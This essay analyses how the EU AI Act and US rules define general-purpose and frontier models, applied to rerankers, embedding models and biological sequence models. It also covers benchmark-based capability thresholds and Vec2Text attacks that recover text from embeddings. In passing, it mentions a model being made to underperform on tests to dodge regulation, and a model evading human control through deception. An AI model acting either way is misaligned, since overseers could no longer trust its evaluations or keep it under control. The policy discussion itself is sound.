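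The European Commission emphasises language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It allows exceptions in both directions, however. A model that meets the rule of thumb can still be too narrow to count, and a model that fails it can still qualify if it is unusually general. Most of the Commission's examples are about narrowness:

| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the rule of thumb? | General-purpose? |
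|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Language model that cannot do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 | No, too little compute | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes, it generates text | No, too narrow |
| Image upscaler | 10^24 | Yes, it generates images | No, too narrow |
| Sound-effects generator that produces poor speech | 10^24 | Yes, it generates speech | No, too narrow |
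| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
| Weather model | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |

The image upscaler is a slightly odd case. The written rule mentions images made from text, but an upscaler starts from another image, so the Commission seems to apply its own rule loosely. In practice, whether a model counts as general-purpose depends mostly on the range of tasks it can do. A speech transcriber, for example, can use ten times the required compute and produce text without being general-purpose.

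### Applying the test to search models

The Commission's training-compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP does not exclude modern search models if the base model's training counts. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 embedding model took 17 times the threshold, and even the version with 0.6 billion parameters took slightly more than the threshold. An older model, the 2019 reranker built on BERT, used less than a three-hundredth of it.

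The output condition excludes embedding models and rerankers, because they output vectors and relevance scores rather than language, images or video. The exception for unusually general models is unlikely to cover an ordinary reranker, because scoring relevance is one narrow task, like transcribing speech.

The exception applies more plausibly to an embedding model. A company can sort its emails into complaints and orders by embedding a few of each kind and putting each new email in the group with the nearest vectors. It can find common themes in a survey by looking for clusters of answers whose vectors are close together. It can also use the same model in its search engine. Search, classification and clustering are arguably distinct tasks, and the vectors can clearly be used in many different systems.

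Recital 98 in the AI Act's preamble offers some further support. It treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a large amount of data through self-supervision, meaning from raw data without human labels. Qwen3's eight-billion-parameter embedding model arguably qualifies, given how much text its base model learned from. But the European Commission evidently does not think scale is enough, because its guidelines cite the same recital and still exclude narrow models trained with plenty of compute.

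The same ambiguity arises in biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a protein model that can generate new protein sequences, predict their structures and label their functions, among other tasks. These tasks all fall within biology, and the Act does not say whether a range of tasks within one field amounts to significant generality. If it does, one could argue that an embedding model qualifies too, because it can organise text in three or four ways. The case for ESM3 is stronger, though, since it produces different kinds of output for different tasks.

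How general an embedding model seems depends largely on whether sorting and clustering count as its work. The model only turns a text into a vector, which other software then uses. Someone defending the embedding model could reply that a chatbot also performs only one operation, predicting the next token. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives the example of a language model that translates posts on a social network. This model looks very general when described as a tool for social media, but narrow when described as a next-token predictor.

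The same paper suggests solving this problem by counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. A chatbot scores high because people can type in any request. An embedding model accepts only one request, to convert a text into a vector, and a developer who wants anything more has to build it. This count seems to measure what worried legislators, since a model that accepts any request can end up doing things its developer never planned for.

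*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, leads to a similar result. It starts with 14 mental abilities and selects four for testing generality. One is "attention and search", which includes finding items that meet given criteria, and a good embedding model might do well at it. The other three are understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning, and a model that cannot express anything would struggle to show competence in them. Such a model might not even be tested, because the procedure first excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.

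Burden and colleagues rate the difficulty of each test question and define a model's level in an ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Of the 15 language models they tested, only four would pass a threshold of 4 for the average level across abilities. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 3.73 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 3.90, so both would fall short, though both easily meet the Commission's rule of thumb. The method measures how well a model performs as well as how widely, so a high threshold brings this test of generality closer to a test of frontier status.

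An ordinary embedding model is probably not general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. The section of the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as general-purpose doesn't mention embedding models or rerankers, and no regulator appears to have ruled on either. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's FAQ, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

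### A language model that only answers yes or no

The Qwen3 reranker is harder to classify because it is still a language model, although the search software uses only its values for "yes" and "no" to produce a score. The model may still be able to generate language, and someone who downloaded the weights could write different software that lets it do so.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model applies regardless of how a company places the model on the market, so the model's own abilities should determine whether it qualifies. Suppose a search company uses one of the best chatbot models, unchanged, to rank a hundred documents for every query. Customers see only the ranked list, but the company is still using a general-purpose frontier model for a narrow job.

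Fine-tuning complicates this, because training a model on relevance judgements can damage its other abilities. The closest comparison is the Commission's example of a sound-effects generator, which can technically generate speech but is good only at sound effects, so it is not general-purpose. A reranker that writes nonsense when asked for anything except a relevance judgement would not be general-purpose either. It would be hard to deny that a reranker was general-purpose if it could still answer questions and write code. Its developer could check by switching text generation back on and running ordinary benchmarks.

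*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) takes a broader view, arguing that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose after fine-tuning for a prediction task because it still relies on an internal representation that supports many tasks. The paper makes this claim for the purposes of its own argument. As a general legal test it would go too far, because it would also cover embedding models that are made from language models but cannot generate text.

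The Qwen3 reranker has only two possible answers, but it receives an instruction along with the texts, so a user could replace the question about relevance with another one, such as whether an email is spam or whether a proof contains a mistake. Burden and colleagues suggest that a model with only a one-bit output may be unable to show logical reasoning except in multiple-choice tests. A reranker could take such a test by scoring each option in turn. How well it would do depends on which abilities it kept after fine-tuning.

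Other rerankers are easier to classify because their developers replaced the layer that assigns a value to every word in the vocabulary with one that produces a single score. These models can't generate text, whatever software surrounds them, unless someone trains a new output layer.

The European Commission's guidelines treat whatever a developer does to its model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Alibaba made both the Qwen3 language models and the rerankers based on them, so on a literal reading the rerankers would be a later stage of a general-purpose model, as would Alibaba's embedding models. A different company that made the same reranker from the downloaded weights would come under separate rules on modified models. It would be strange for two identical rerankers to have a different legal status, so this reading probably stretches the guidelines too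 far.

The practical consequences are modest. Developers of ordinary general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission notes that free, open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation. A reranker that passed the generality test would still have to be close to the best models to count as frontier. In the tests by Burden and colleagues, a language model with seven billion parameters averaged 3.68, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 5.33. A reranker built from a model of that size would not have been near the frontier even if fine-tuning had not weakened it.

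### Can regulators measure closeness to the best?

A relative definition needs some way to rank general-purpose models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked one out for the EU. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. They interpret this sum as general capability. Each benchmark has its own weight:

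| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard questions that can take an expert more than half an hour | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Difficult mathematics problems | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The formula multiplies each benchmark result, written as a fraction, by its weight, then adds the four products and subtracts 5.25. A model with 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% on the four benchmarks would score 1.82 + 1.64 + 1.38 + 1.78 − 5.25, or about 1.37. The illustrative threshold is GPT-4o's score of 0.99, so this model would count as having high-impact capabilities.

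The formula's obvious weakness is that its benchmarks can saturate, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmarks can no longer separate them. A model with 99% on every benchmark would score 4.80 and one with 97% would score 4.60, out of a possible 4.90, even if the first were far better at work the benchmarks don't test. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated. They would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models were within one percentage point of its ceiling, and they recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months.

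Regular updates would help, but they make the definition harder to follow. A regulator that replaces a benchmark has to test older models on the new one before it can say which models are a year behind. The threshold also has to rise, because newer models overtook GPT-4o long ago and a threshold left at 0.99 would now cover many models that are far from the frontier.

Developers could also make a model do badly on tests on purpose to escape regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that low scores would hurt the model's reputation with customers, and that a regulator could run the tests itself and use the higher result. The point about reputation is convincing for a model on sale, but less so for one that a company keeps for internal use, because it has no customers.

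This matters little for search models, because the proposed procedure saves money by starting with MMLU-Pro alone and stopping if a model scores below 65%. The model must write out its reasoning before it answers, which an embedding model cannot do. A reranker that can still generate text could at least be tested this way.

The other common objection is that developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, so a capability definition comes too late to control the training itself. The EU addresses this by using compute as an early warning. A developer that expects to cross the 10^25 threshold must notify the European Commission before training ends, and can include forecasts of benchmark results to argue that the model won't be among the most advanced. SB 1047's clause also relied on reasonable expectations. Hobbhahn and colleagues caution that abilities are still hard to predict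 from the scale of training, so such forecasts can be too high or too low.

Under the wording from Seoul, a developer must also guess what its competitors will release, because a rival's launch can raise the threshold without warning. The one-year definitions avoid this problem. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, for example, a model released in December 2027 has to beat models that were already in wide use in December 2026. The developer can know the threshold a year in advance, though not whether its model will meet it.

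Even with better benchmarks, a definition based on general capability would miss some dangerous narrow models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on certain kinds of data could have dangerous capabilities and still score poorly on general benchmarks. Their definition excludes such a model, but they suggest that auditors could add separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a model could qualify as frontier by meeting any one of them.

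## Frontier as dangerous capability, whatever the size

Under a definition based on dangerous capability, a model counts as frontier if it could contribute to a catastrophe, whatever its size or range of tasks. A narrow model can meet this definition because its one capability can be dangerous even if it fails every test of general ability.

### Newsom's veto

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known case for looking beyond size when he vetoed SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53. Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He argued that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could make the public feel safer than it was.

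The message gives no example of such a model, and "may emerge" is a prediction. Newsom also wanted lawmakers to consider whether people use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. But how people use a model is separate from what it can do. A reranker that sorts patient records for a hospital handles sensitive data, yet it couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

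Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that nobody can enforce limits on use once a developer has built an unsafe system. Also, if some small models are as dangerous as large ones, as Newsom suggested they might be, that is a reason to regulate both, but his veto meant that the bill's safety duties applied to neither. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has no provision for small, specialised models either.

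### The definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 had already tried to define models partly by the danger they posed. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces its wording. The order's main definition covered strong performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, and it gave three examples:

- making it much easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
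- finding and exploiting weaknesses in software automatically, as part of powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception.

A model met this part of the definition if it had the dangerous capability or could easily be modified to have it, even if it had safeguards against misuse. But the definition also required broad training data, usefulness in many contexts and at least tens of billions of parameters, so it would have excluded a small model with only one dangerous capability.

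The order's temporary definition also covered any model trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, whatever the model's size or generality. Training Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 embedding model took slightly more than 10^23 operations, so the order would have covered a similar model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text.

Even this was only an indirect test of danger, because it relied on the type of training data and the amount of compute. *Legal Considerations* explains that lawmakers use such proxies because risk is even harder to measure than capability, although a direct measure would let them exempt advanced models that are clearly harmless.

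President Trump revoked that order, but his own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has a category of "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the 2026 order as treating advanced AI as a potential dual-use tool, with both beneficial and harmful uses, but the order is about cybersecurity. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) report that it lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. They consider such a voluntary and partly classified arrangement inadequate for biology.

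AI companies mostly use tests of dangerous capability in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out when a model needs extra precautions. One practical reason, given in the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large, harmless ones.

### Specialised biological models

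The best real examples of narrow, potentially dangerous AI are models that work with biological data. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that some do many biological tasks and others only one, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about nine trillion units of DNA and can predict the effects of mutations and generate long DNA sequences. Scientists use such models to develop vaccines and drugs, but the same abilities might help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

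These models took far less compute than the leading chatbots:

| Model | Works with | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23 by a factor of | Below 10^26 by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | 170 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 | 93 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23 | 44 |

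Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the figure for xTrimoPGLM, and Melissa Hopkins gives the one for Evo 2 in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Single-task models tend to be further below the general threshold. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models, which generate sequences, use about ten times as much training compute as specialised models such as AlphaFold.

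Alibaba's largest embedding model, which helps people find documents, took 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, which can design DNA, took only about a third more. A compute threshold cannot separate the two unless it also accounts for their training data, as the 2023 order did.

The ESM3 figure needs a correction. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* attributes it to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but it almost certainly belongs to the largest. One pass through the 771 billion tokens of training data would have taken the smallest version only

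6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The smallest version is also the one anyone can download. It is probably below even the 10^23 threshold set specifically for biology, since its developer would have had to run it through the data more than fifteen times to exceed that.

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological AI tools for their potential for misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 in a "Red" group of high concern and 15 in an "Amber" group that needs case-by-case assessment. The other 29, about half, are in neither group.

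Access is often unrestricted. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that 61.5% of the tools in the most worrying group (eight of 13) were fully open-source. The original assessment found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage*, looked at a broader collection of more than 360 biological models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards. Many of those models probably don't need any, though, and the most capable ones tended to have more protection.

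The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect human cells out of its training data, which made the model worse at predictions about such viruses, as intended. This protection may not last. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which other researchers trained the model further on the kind of data its developers had left out, and it regained a modest amount of ability.

There is also good evidence against the most alarming claims. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests. Scientists have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those viruses were viable. But a new sequence isn't necessarily harmful, and people without laboratory training still find the physical work hard. *The Case for ESM3* estimates that ESM3 could ease four of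 the seven steps towards a biological attack, but calls this a subjective judgement and cites researchers who doubt that today's tools add much real-world risk.

Hopkins takes a position between these views. She thinks a very small number of biological models pose risks on a par with those of frontier systems and deserve government evaluation. She expects chatbots mainly to increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while biological models could increase the harm that the worst pathogen does.

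If Hopkins is right, Newsom's warning applies to a handful of specialised models, and the EU's law would not cover them. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk only if it is general-purpose, so a narrow model is excluded however dangerous it is. Legislators evidently had biology in mind, since the AI Act's preamble mentions weapons development and an annex lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. But ESM3 does not take human language as input or produce it as output, and *The Case for ESM3* concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

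### Should these models have their own rules?

Regulators could control a dangerous biological model without calling it a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reserves "frontier" for state-of-the-art general-purpose models with advanced reasoning and treats biological tools as a separate category. It focuses on the risks that arise when frontier models operate these tools or help people use them, such as making the tools usable by people who lack the expertise and helping skilled attackers develop more advanced threats.

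The argument for separate categories depends on what the frontier category is for. *Legal Considerations* gives unpredictability as one of the main justifications for the frontier category. Developers expect a new, broadly capable model to have abilities that nobody foresaw, so it makes sense to test it widely and require reports when something goes wrong. With a specialised biological model, regulators know roughly which harm to look for and can choose measures to address it.

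Those measures look different from the rules for chatbots. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes grading biological data by hazard and keeping the most hazardous data in secure computing facilities. Developers could train models there but could not remove the weights of any model trained on that data. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders, whichever model designed the sequence. Some protections for chatbots don't carry over. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests because users state them in words, but a model that receives only a protein sequence gets no explanation of how the user plans to use it.

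Calling every dangerous model "frontier" would also change the word's meaning, because it would no longer indicate how advanced a model is. An old, small model would stay in the category as long as someone could misuse it, however far behind the state of the art it fell.

Specialised models can be unpredictable too. Benjamin Trump and colleagues point out that biological models learn patterns from more data than any ordinary review can inspect, so they may surprise their developers. Trump and colleagues want restrictions to depend on a specific ability that tests have demonstrated, such as making a sensitive kind of laboratory work easier, rather than on a model's brand or family. This seems the best solution, because the rule would apply equally to a chatbot and a protein model with the same dangerous ability, and nobody would have to decide whether either was "frontier".

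### Could a search model be dangerous by itself?

Rerankers and embedding models fall short of this definition because they have little dangerous capability. An ordinary reranker or embedding model can't write malicious software or explain how to make a weapon, and any hazardous information in the search results was already in the collection. These models also can't make plans or operate other software, which rules out most ways of escaping human control.

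A model that only outputs a number can still be dangerous. Like rerankers, some biological tools take a candidate and return a prediction about it, and several in RAND's Red group predict which mutations might help a pathogen evade the immune system. The risk depends on what the score measures. A patient reader could judge a document's relevance without any AI, whereas discovering a mutation's effect might take a laboratory experiment. If a developer retrained a reranker to score mutations, regulators should treat it as a biological model.

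A reranker that can still generate text is another exception, and its developer would have to test it like any other small language model.

It is unclear whether any developer has tested a reranker or an embedding model for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's overview of safety frameworks mentions neither type of model and gives weapons and advanced cyberattacks as the main concerns. A framework with thresholds for those dangers could in principle cover any model that reached them. But evaluators commonly test a model by asking it questions or setting it tasks, and an embedding model cannot respond to either.

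The overview describes an approach that would work better, in which evaluators start with a scenario that leads to severe harm and ask whether the model could uniquely enable it. An ordinary reranker almost certainly couldn't, because an attacker could replace it with a rival product or with a keyword search and more reading. Whether better search makes a large model more dangerous is a separate question about the whole system.

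### Recovering text from embeddings

Embedding models do have one well-documented security problem. Many companies store the vectors of their documents in another firm's database, assuming that nobody can read a list of numbers. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can often turn the vectors back into text.

The attacker needs a stolen vector e and access to the embedding model φ that produced it. The task is to find the text x whose own vector is closest to the stolen one:

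x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

Here cos is cosine similarity, and x̂ is the text that maximises it. There are too many possible texts to try them all, so Morris and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text from the vector. Their method, Vec2Text, then runs the guess through the embedding model and compares the new vector with the stolen one. A second language model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the process repeats. If the stolen vector came from "Anna has asthma" and the guess was "Anna has a cold", the difference between the vectors would help the second model find the right illness.

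On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the system's initial guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, it got 41% of the passages exactly right, and 92% when it also kept several alternative corrections at each round.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) later tried the same method on newer commercial models, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one sentence, and counted a text as recovered if it matched the original, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

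| Year of test | Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% |
| 2023 | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| 2023 | OpenAI ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| 2026 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Health-related requests, 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| 2026 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General requests, 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
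| 2026 | Mistral's mistral-embed | Health-related requests, 60–80 characters | 31.6% |
| 2026 | GTR-base | Health-related requests, 60–80 characters | 14.8% |

The figures from the two years aren't directly comparable. GTR-base appears in both, and its rate fell from 92% to 14.8%, but the texts were different. Elaasar and Lopes also allowed at most five rounds of correction and didn't consider alternative guesses, so a more persistent attacker would probably recover more. The health-related requests may also have been easy targets because many used stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Longer texts are harder to recover in full, since a single vector has to represent more words.

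An attacker doesn't need a perfect copy to do harm. Morris and colleagues also tested short extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. Vec2Text recovered 26% of the extracts exactly, but it recovered the patient's full name in 89% of them.

The attack also takes fairly little compute. Elaasar and Lopes trained both language models they needed for text-embedding-3-small in about two and a half days on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a more recent attack that works on any embedding model without separate training for each one. On emails from the energy company Enron, it leaked sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every embedding model tested.

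Defenders have had mixed results. Morris and colleagues found that adding a certain level of random noise to the vectors cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. They presented this as a defence against simple attacks, and more sophisticated ones may get around it. Another proposal was to multiply every vector by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that this fails because the attacker can divide each vector by its length. Multiplication changes a vector's length but not its direction, which holds the information.

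This is a serious harm to privacy, but it isn't a catastrophic capability. The attacker learns only what was in the stored texts and gains no new ability to make weapons or break into computers. The harm is limited to the people and organisations those texts concern. A breach at a hospital could expose millions of patients, but a stolen copy of the original records would be at least as bad. The attacker's own language models, not the embedding model, carry out the attack, after someone has failed to protect the database.

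Rerankers largely avoid the problem because they leave no detailed vector to steal. For embedding models, the remedy depends little on how advanced the model is. GTR-base was an old model when Elaasar and Lopes tested it, and its vectors still revealed some of the texts. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the raw data, and *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* advises companies to treat leaked embeddings as leaked documents. If the documents are dangerous, such as restricted research on pathogens, their owner should restrict the vectors in the same way.

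## Frontier as the best at one task

Engineers and companies that sell search models often call a model "frontier" because it is the best at one job. In this sense, a reranker can be at the frontier of document ranking even if it can do nothing else, and its potential for harm is irrelevant.

### The case for a frontier in every task

In an early example, Jina AI's *Jina Embeddings v3* (2024) announced a "frontier" embedding model with 570 million parameters. The company based the claim on a benchmark where its model outperformed the latest ones from OpenAI and Cohere. The title of Cohere's *Embed 5* now uses the word too, advertising "Frontier Embedding Models for Enterprise". The software company Elastic bought Jina AI in 2025, and Elastic's *Jina AI search models* promises "frontier accuracy at a fraction of the compute cost".

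The advertising has a serious engineering argument behind it. A search engine may have to score a hundred documents for every query, so a slightly better model is little use if it costs a hundred times as much to run. ZeroEntropy's *Specialized Small Models for Specialized Core Tasks*, from a company that trains rerankers and embedding models, argues that a general language model must relearn the task from its instructions on every call, while a specialised model has the behaviour built into its weights. Most of the company's models have between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The company says they typically cost about a hundredth as much as a frontier language model for the same narrow task, though this is a seller's estimate.

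ZeroEntropy makes this case without calling its own models "frontier". "Frontier LLM [large language model] providers sell generality; we sell specialization," the company writes in its *FAQ*. It expects companies to surround frontier language models with small specialised ones. Vendors of nearly identical products therefore disagree about whether those products are "frontier".

Engineers also use a more precise version of the claim, the Pareto frontier, which takes size into account. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 uses 271 million parameters when it processes only text. It scored 78.7 on a benchmark for searching computer code, the highest score of any model on the leaderboard with under four billion parameters. Schechter Vera and colleagues report that it came within two points of the leader, which is 28 times larger. A compressed version needs only 191 megabytes of memory on a phone, which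 makes the model more useful than the leader to a developer who wants code search to work offline.

The claim is weaker for ordinary text. Two smaller models beat EmbeddingGemma 2 on multilingual text and one beats it on English, so it is not on the Pareto frontier for either. The Google team points out that those smaller models handle only text, while EmbeddingGemma 2 also handles images, sound and video.

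### How researchers measure retrieval

The standard test for embedding models is the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, or MTEB. Its multilingual successor, described in *MMTEB*, has more than 500 tasks in over 1,000 languages, and researchers build smaller benchmarks from this collection. Google's team used 162 tasks of ten types, which include retrieval and reranking but also sorting texts into categories and matching sentences with their translations. A model can therefore rank highly on MTEB partly because it does well on tasks that have little to do with search.

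The ranking also depends on how researchers average the scores. EmbeddingGemma 2 beats its predecessor on multilingual text by 61.36 to 61.15 if every task counts equally, but the older model wins by 54.31 to 53.82 if every type of task counts equally. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) makes the same point about the multilingual leaderboard as a whole.

For retrieval itself, the usual measure is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. People first grade how relevant each document is to a query. A document then earns its grade divided by a number that grows with its position in the list, so a good document is worth less the further down it appears:

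DCG@10 = Σ grade(i) / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / DCG@10 of the best possible order

Suppose the pet shop's website now holds five documents, and a customer asks again whether dogs can eat grapes. The embedding search returns them in this order, with grades from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer):

| Position | Document | Grade | Divided by | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
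| 1 | Dogs can eat apples | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Grapes can cause kidney failure in pets | 3 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| 3 | Signs that a dog has eaten something poisonous | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Raisins, which are dried grapes, are dangerous for dogs | 2 | 2.32 | 0.86 |
| 5 | The shop closes at six on Sundays | 0 | 2.58 | 0 |

The points add up to 3.25. The best possible order has the grades 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and totals 3 + 1.26 + 0.50 = 4.76, so the search scores 3.25 / 4.76, or about 0.68. If a reranker swapped only the first two documents, the score would rise to 0.92.

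On harder benchmarks such as BRIGHT, the relevant document may share neither words nor an obvious topic with the query. In one of BRIGHT's twelve sets of queries, each query is a programming puzzle, and the relevant documents are other puzzles that need the same technique. In the largest recent comparison of rerankers, the best nDCG@10 was 0.263 on BRIGHT and 0.766 on ordinary web search.

Weak rerankers only partly explain the low BRIGHT scores. In two of BRIGHT's datasets, the keyword search that supplied the candidates found a relevant document for only about a fifth of the queries, so for the other queries the rerankers had no relevant document to move up.

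### Which embedding models lead

The top embedding model changes often. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reported that a model from the American chip maker NVIDIA ranked first on the multilingual leaderboard as of 21 October 2025. By the following spring, Microsoft's largest Harrier model led a major ranking. In July, NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3 Embed and reported the best results on RTEB, a benchmark that tests only retrieval. The Nemotron family still led RTEB on 30 November, according to Oldridge's *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (2026).

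| Date | Model | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | NVIDIA Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 8 billion | First on multilingual MTEB |
| February 2026 | Jina AI jina-embeddings-v5-text-small | 677 million | 67.7 on multilingual MTEB |
| Spring 2026 | Microsoft Harrier, largest version | 27 billion | First on a leading embedding ranking |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Embed, large | 8 billion | 78.5 on RTEB, first place |
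| July 2026 | NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Embed, small | 1 billion | 72.4 on RTEB |
| October 2026 | Google EmbeddingGemma 2 | 271 million for text | 61.4 on multilingual MTEB |

RTEB and MTEB scores are not comparable. Jina AI says its *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) has the highest score of any multilingual embedding model under one billion parameters, which is a narrower claim than first place overall.

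No model is best at every retrieval task. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Spitz, 2026) compared 33 retrievers on seven datasets without tuning any of them. NV-Embed-v2 was best on four datasets but slow to answer queries. SPLADE-v3, a much faster model that works more like a keyword search, nearly matched it overall and came first on a popular web-search dataset. A third model was best at following instructions about what to look for.

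Vendors can also choose tests that suit their products. ZeroEntropy's *The Best Multilingual Embedding Model in 2026* (2026) ranks the company's own zembed-1 first of 16 models on benchmarks the company selected. The result may be accurate, but it doesn't show which model is best for someone else's documents.

### Specialised rerankers against large general models

A general language model can do a reranker's job if someone gives it a query and some documents and asks which are relevant. *A Comparative Reproducibility Study of Jev and Leading Reranking Models* (Ebrahimi, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with five specialised or open rerankers of up to seven billion parameters. Every model reranked the same 100 candidate documents per query on 14 datasets. The study used GPT-4o-mini in three ways: to answer yes or no for each document, to grade each document from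 0 to 3, and to pick the best document from the whole list.

| nDCG@10 | Qwen3 reranker, 0.6 billion | Best of the five rerankers | GPT-4o-mini, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (2019 set) | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.748 |
| Covid research | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Financial questions | 0.397 | 0.460 | 0.368 |
| BRIGHT: biology | 0.169 | 0.242 | 0.390 |
| BRIGHT: earth science | 0.276 | 0.298 | 0.488 |
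| BRIGHT: competition mathematics | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.076 |

The best of the five rerankers beat GPT-4o-mini on seven of the eight ordinary datasets. That comparison favours the small models, because it picks the best reranker separately for each dataset. The Qwen3 reranker alone beat GPT-4o-mini on five of the eight, which is still impressive for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini won on five of the six BRIGHT datasets, mostly by wide margins.

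GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even when it came out in 2024, so the experiment can't show that small rerankers beat the best general models of late 2026 on ordinary search. Today's models may well do better on BRIGHT.

*Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026), a larger study of newer systems, compared nine dedicated rerankers with 19 "decision models", a type of model that appeared in September 2026. A decision model answers yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions about any subject and returns a probability for each answer, without writing text. It is much more flexible than a reranker but less flexible than a chatbot. Gruber used 35 test sets in six groups. The overall score below is the average across the groups. BEIR is a collection of mostly ordinary search tasks.

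| System | Type | Parameters | Overall | BEIR | BRIGHT | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | Reranker | Undisclosed | 0.540 | 0.547 | 0.235 | $5.05 |
| Voyage Rerank 3 | Reranker | Undisclosed | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.233 | $2.84 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 26.1 billion | 0.540 | 0.528 | 0.253 | $1.27 |
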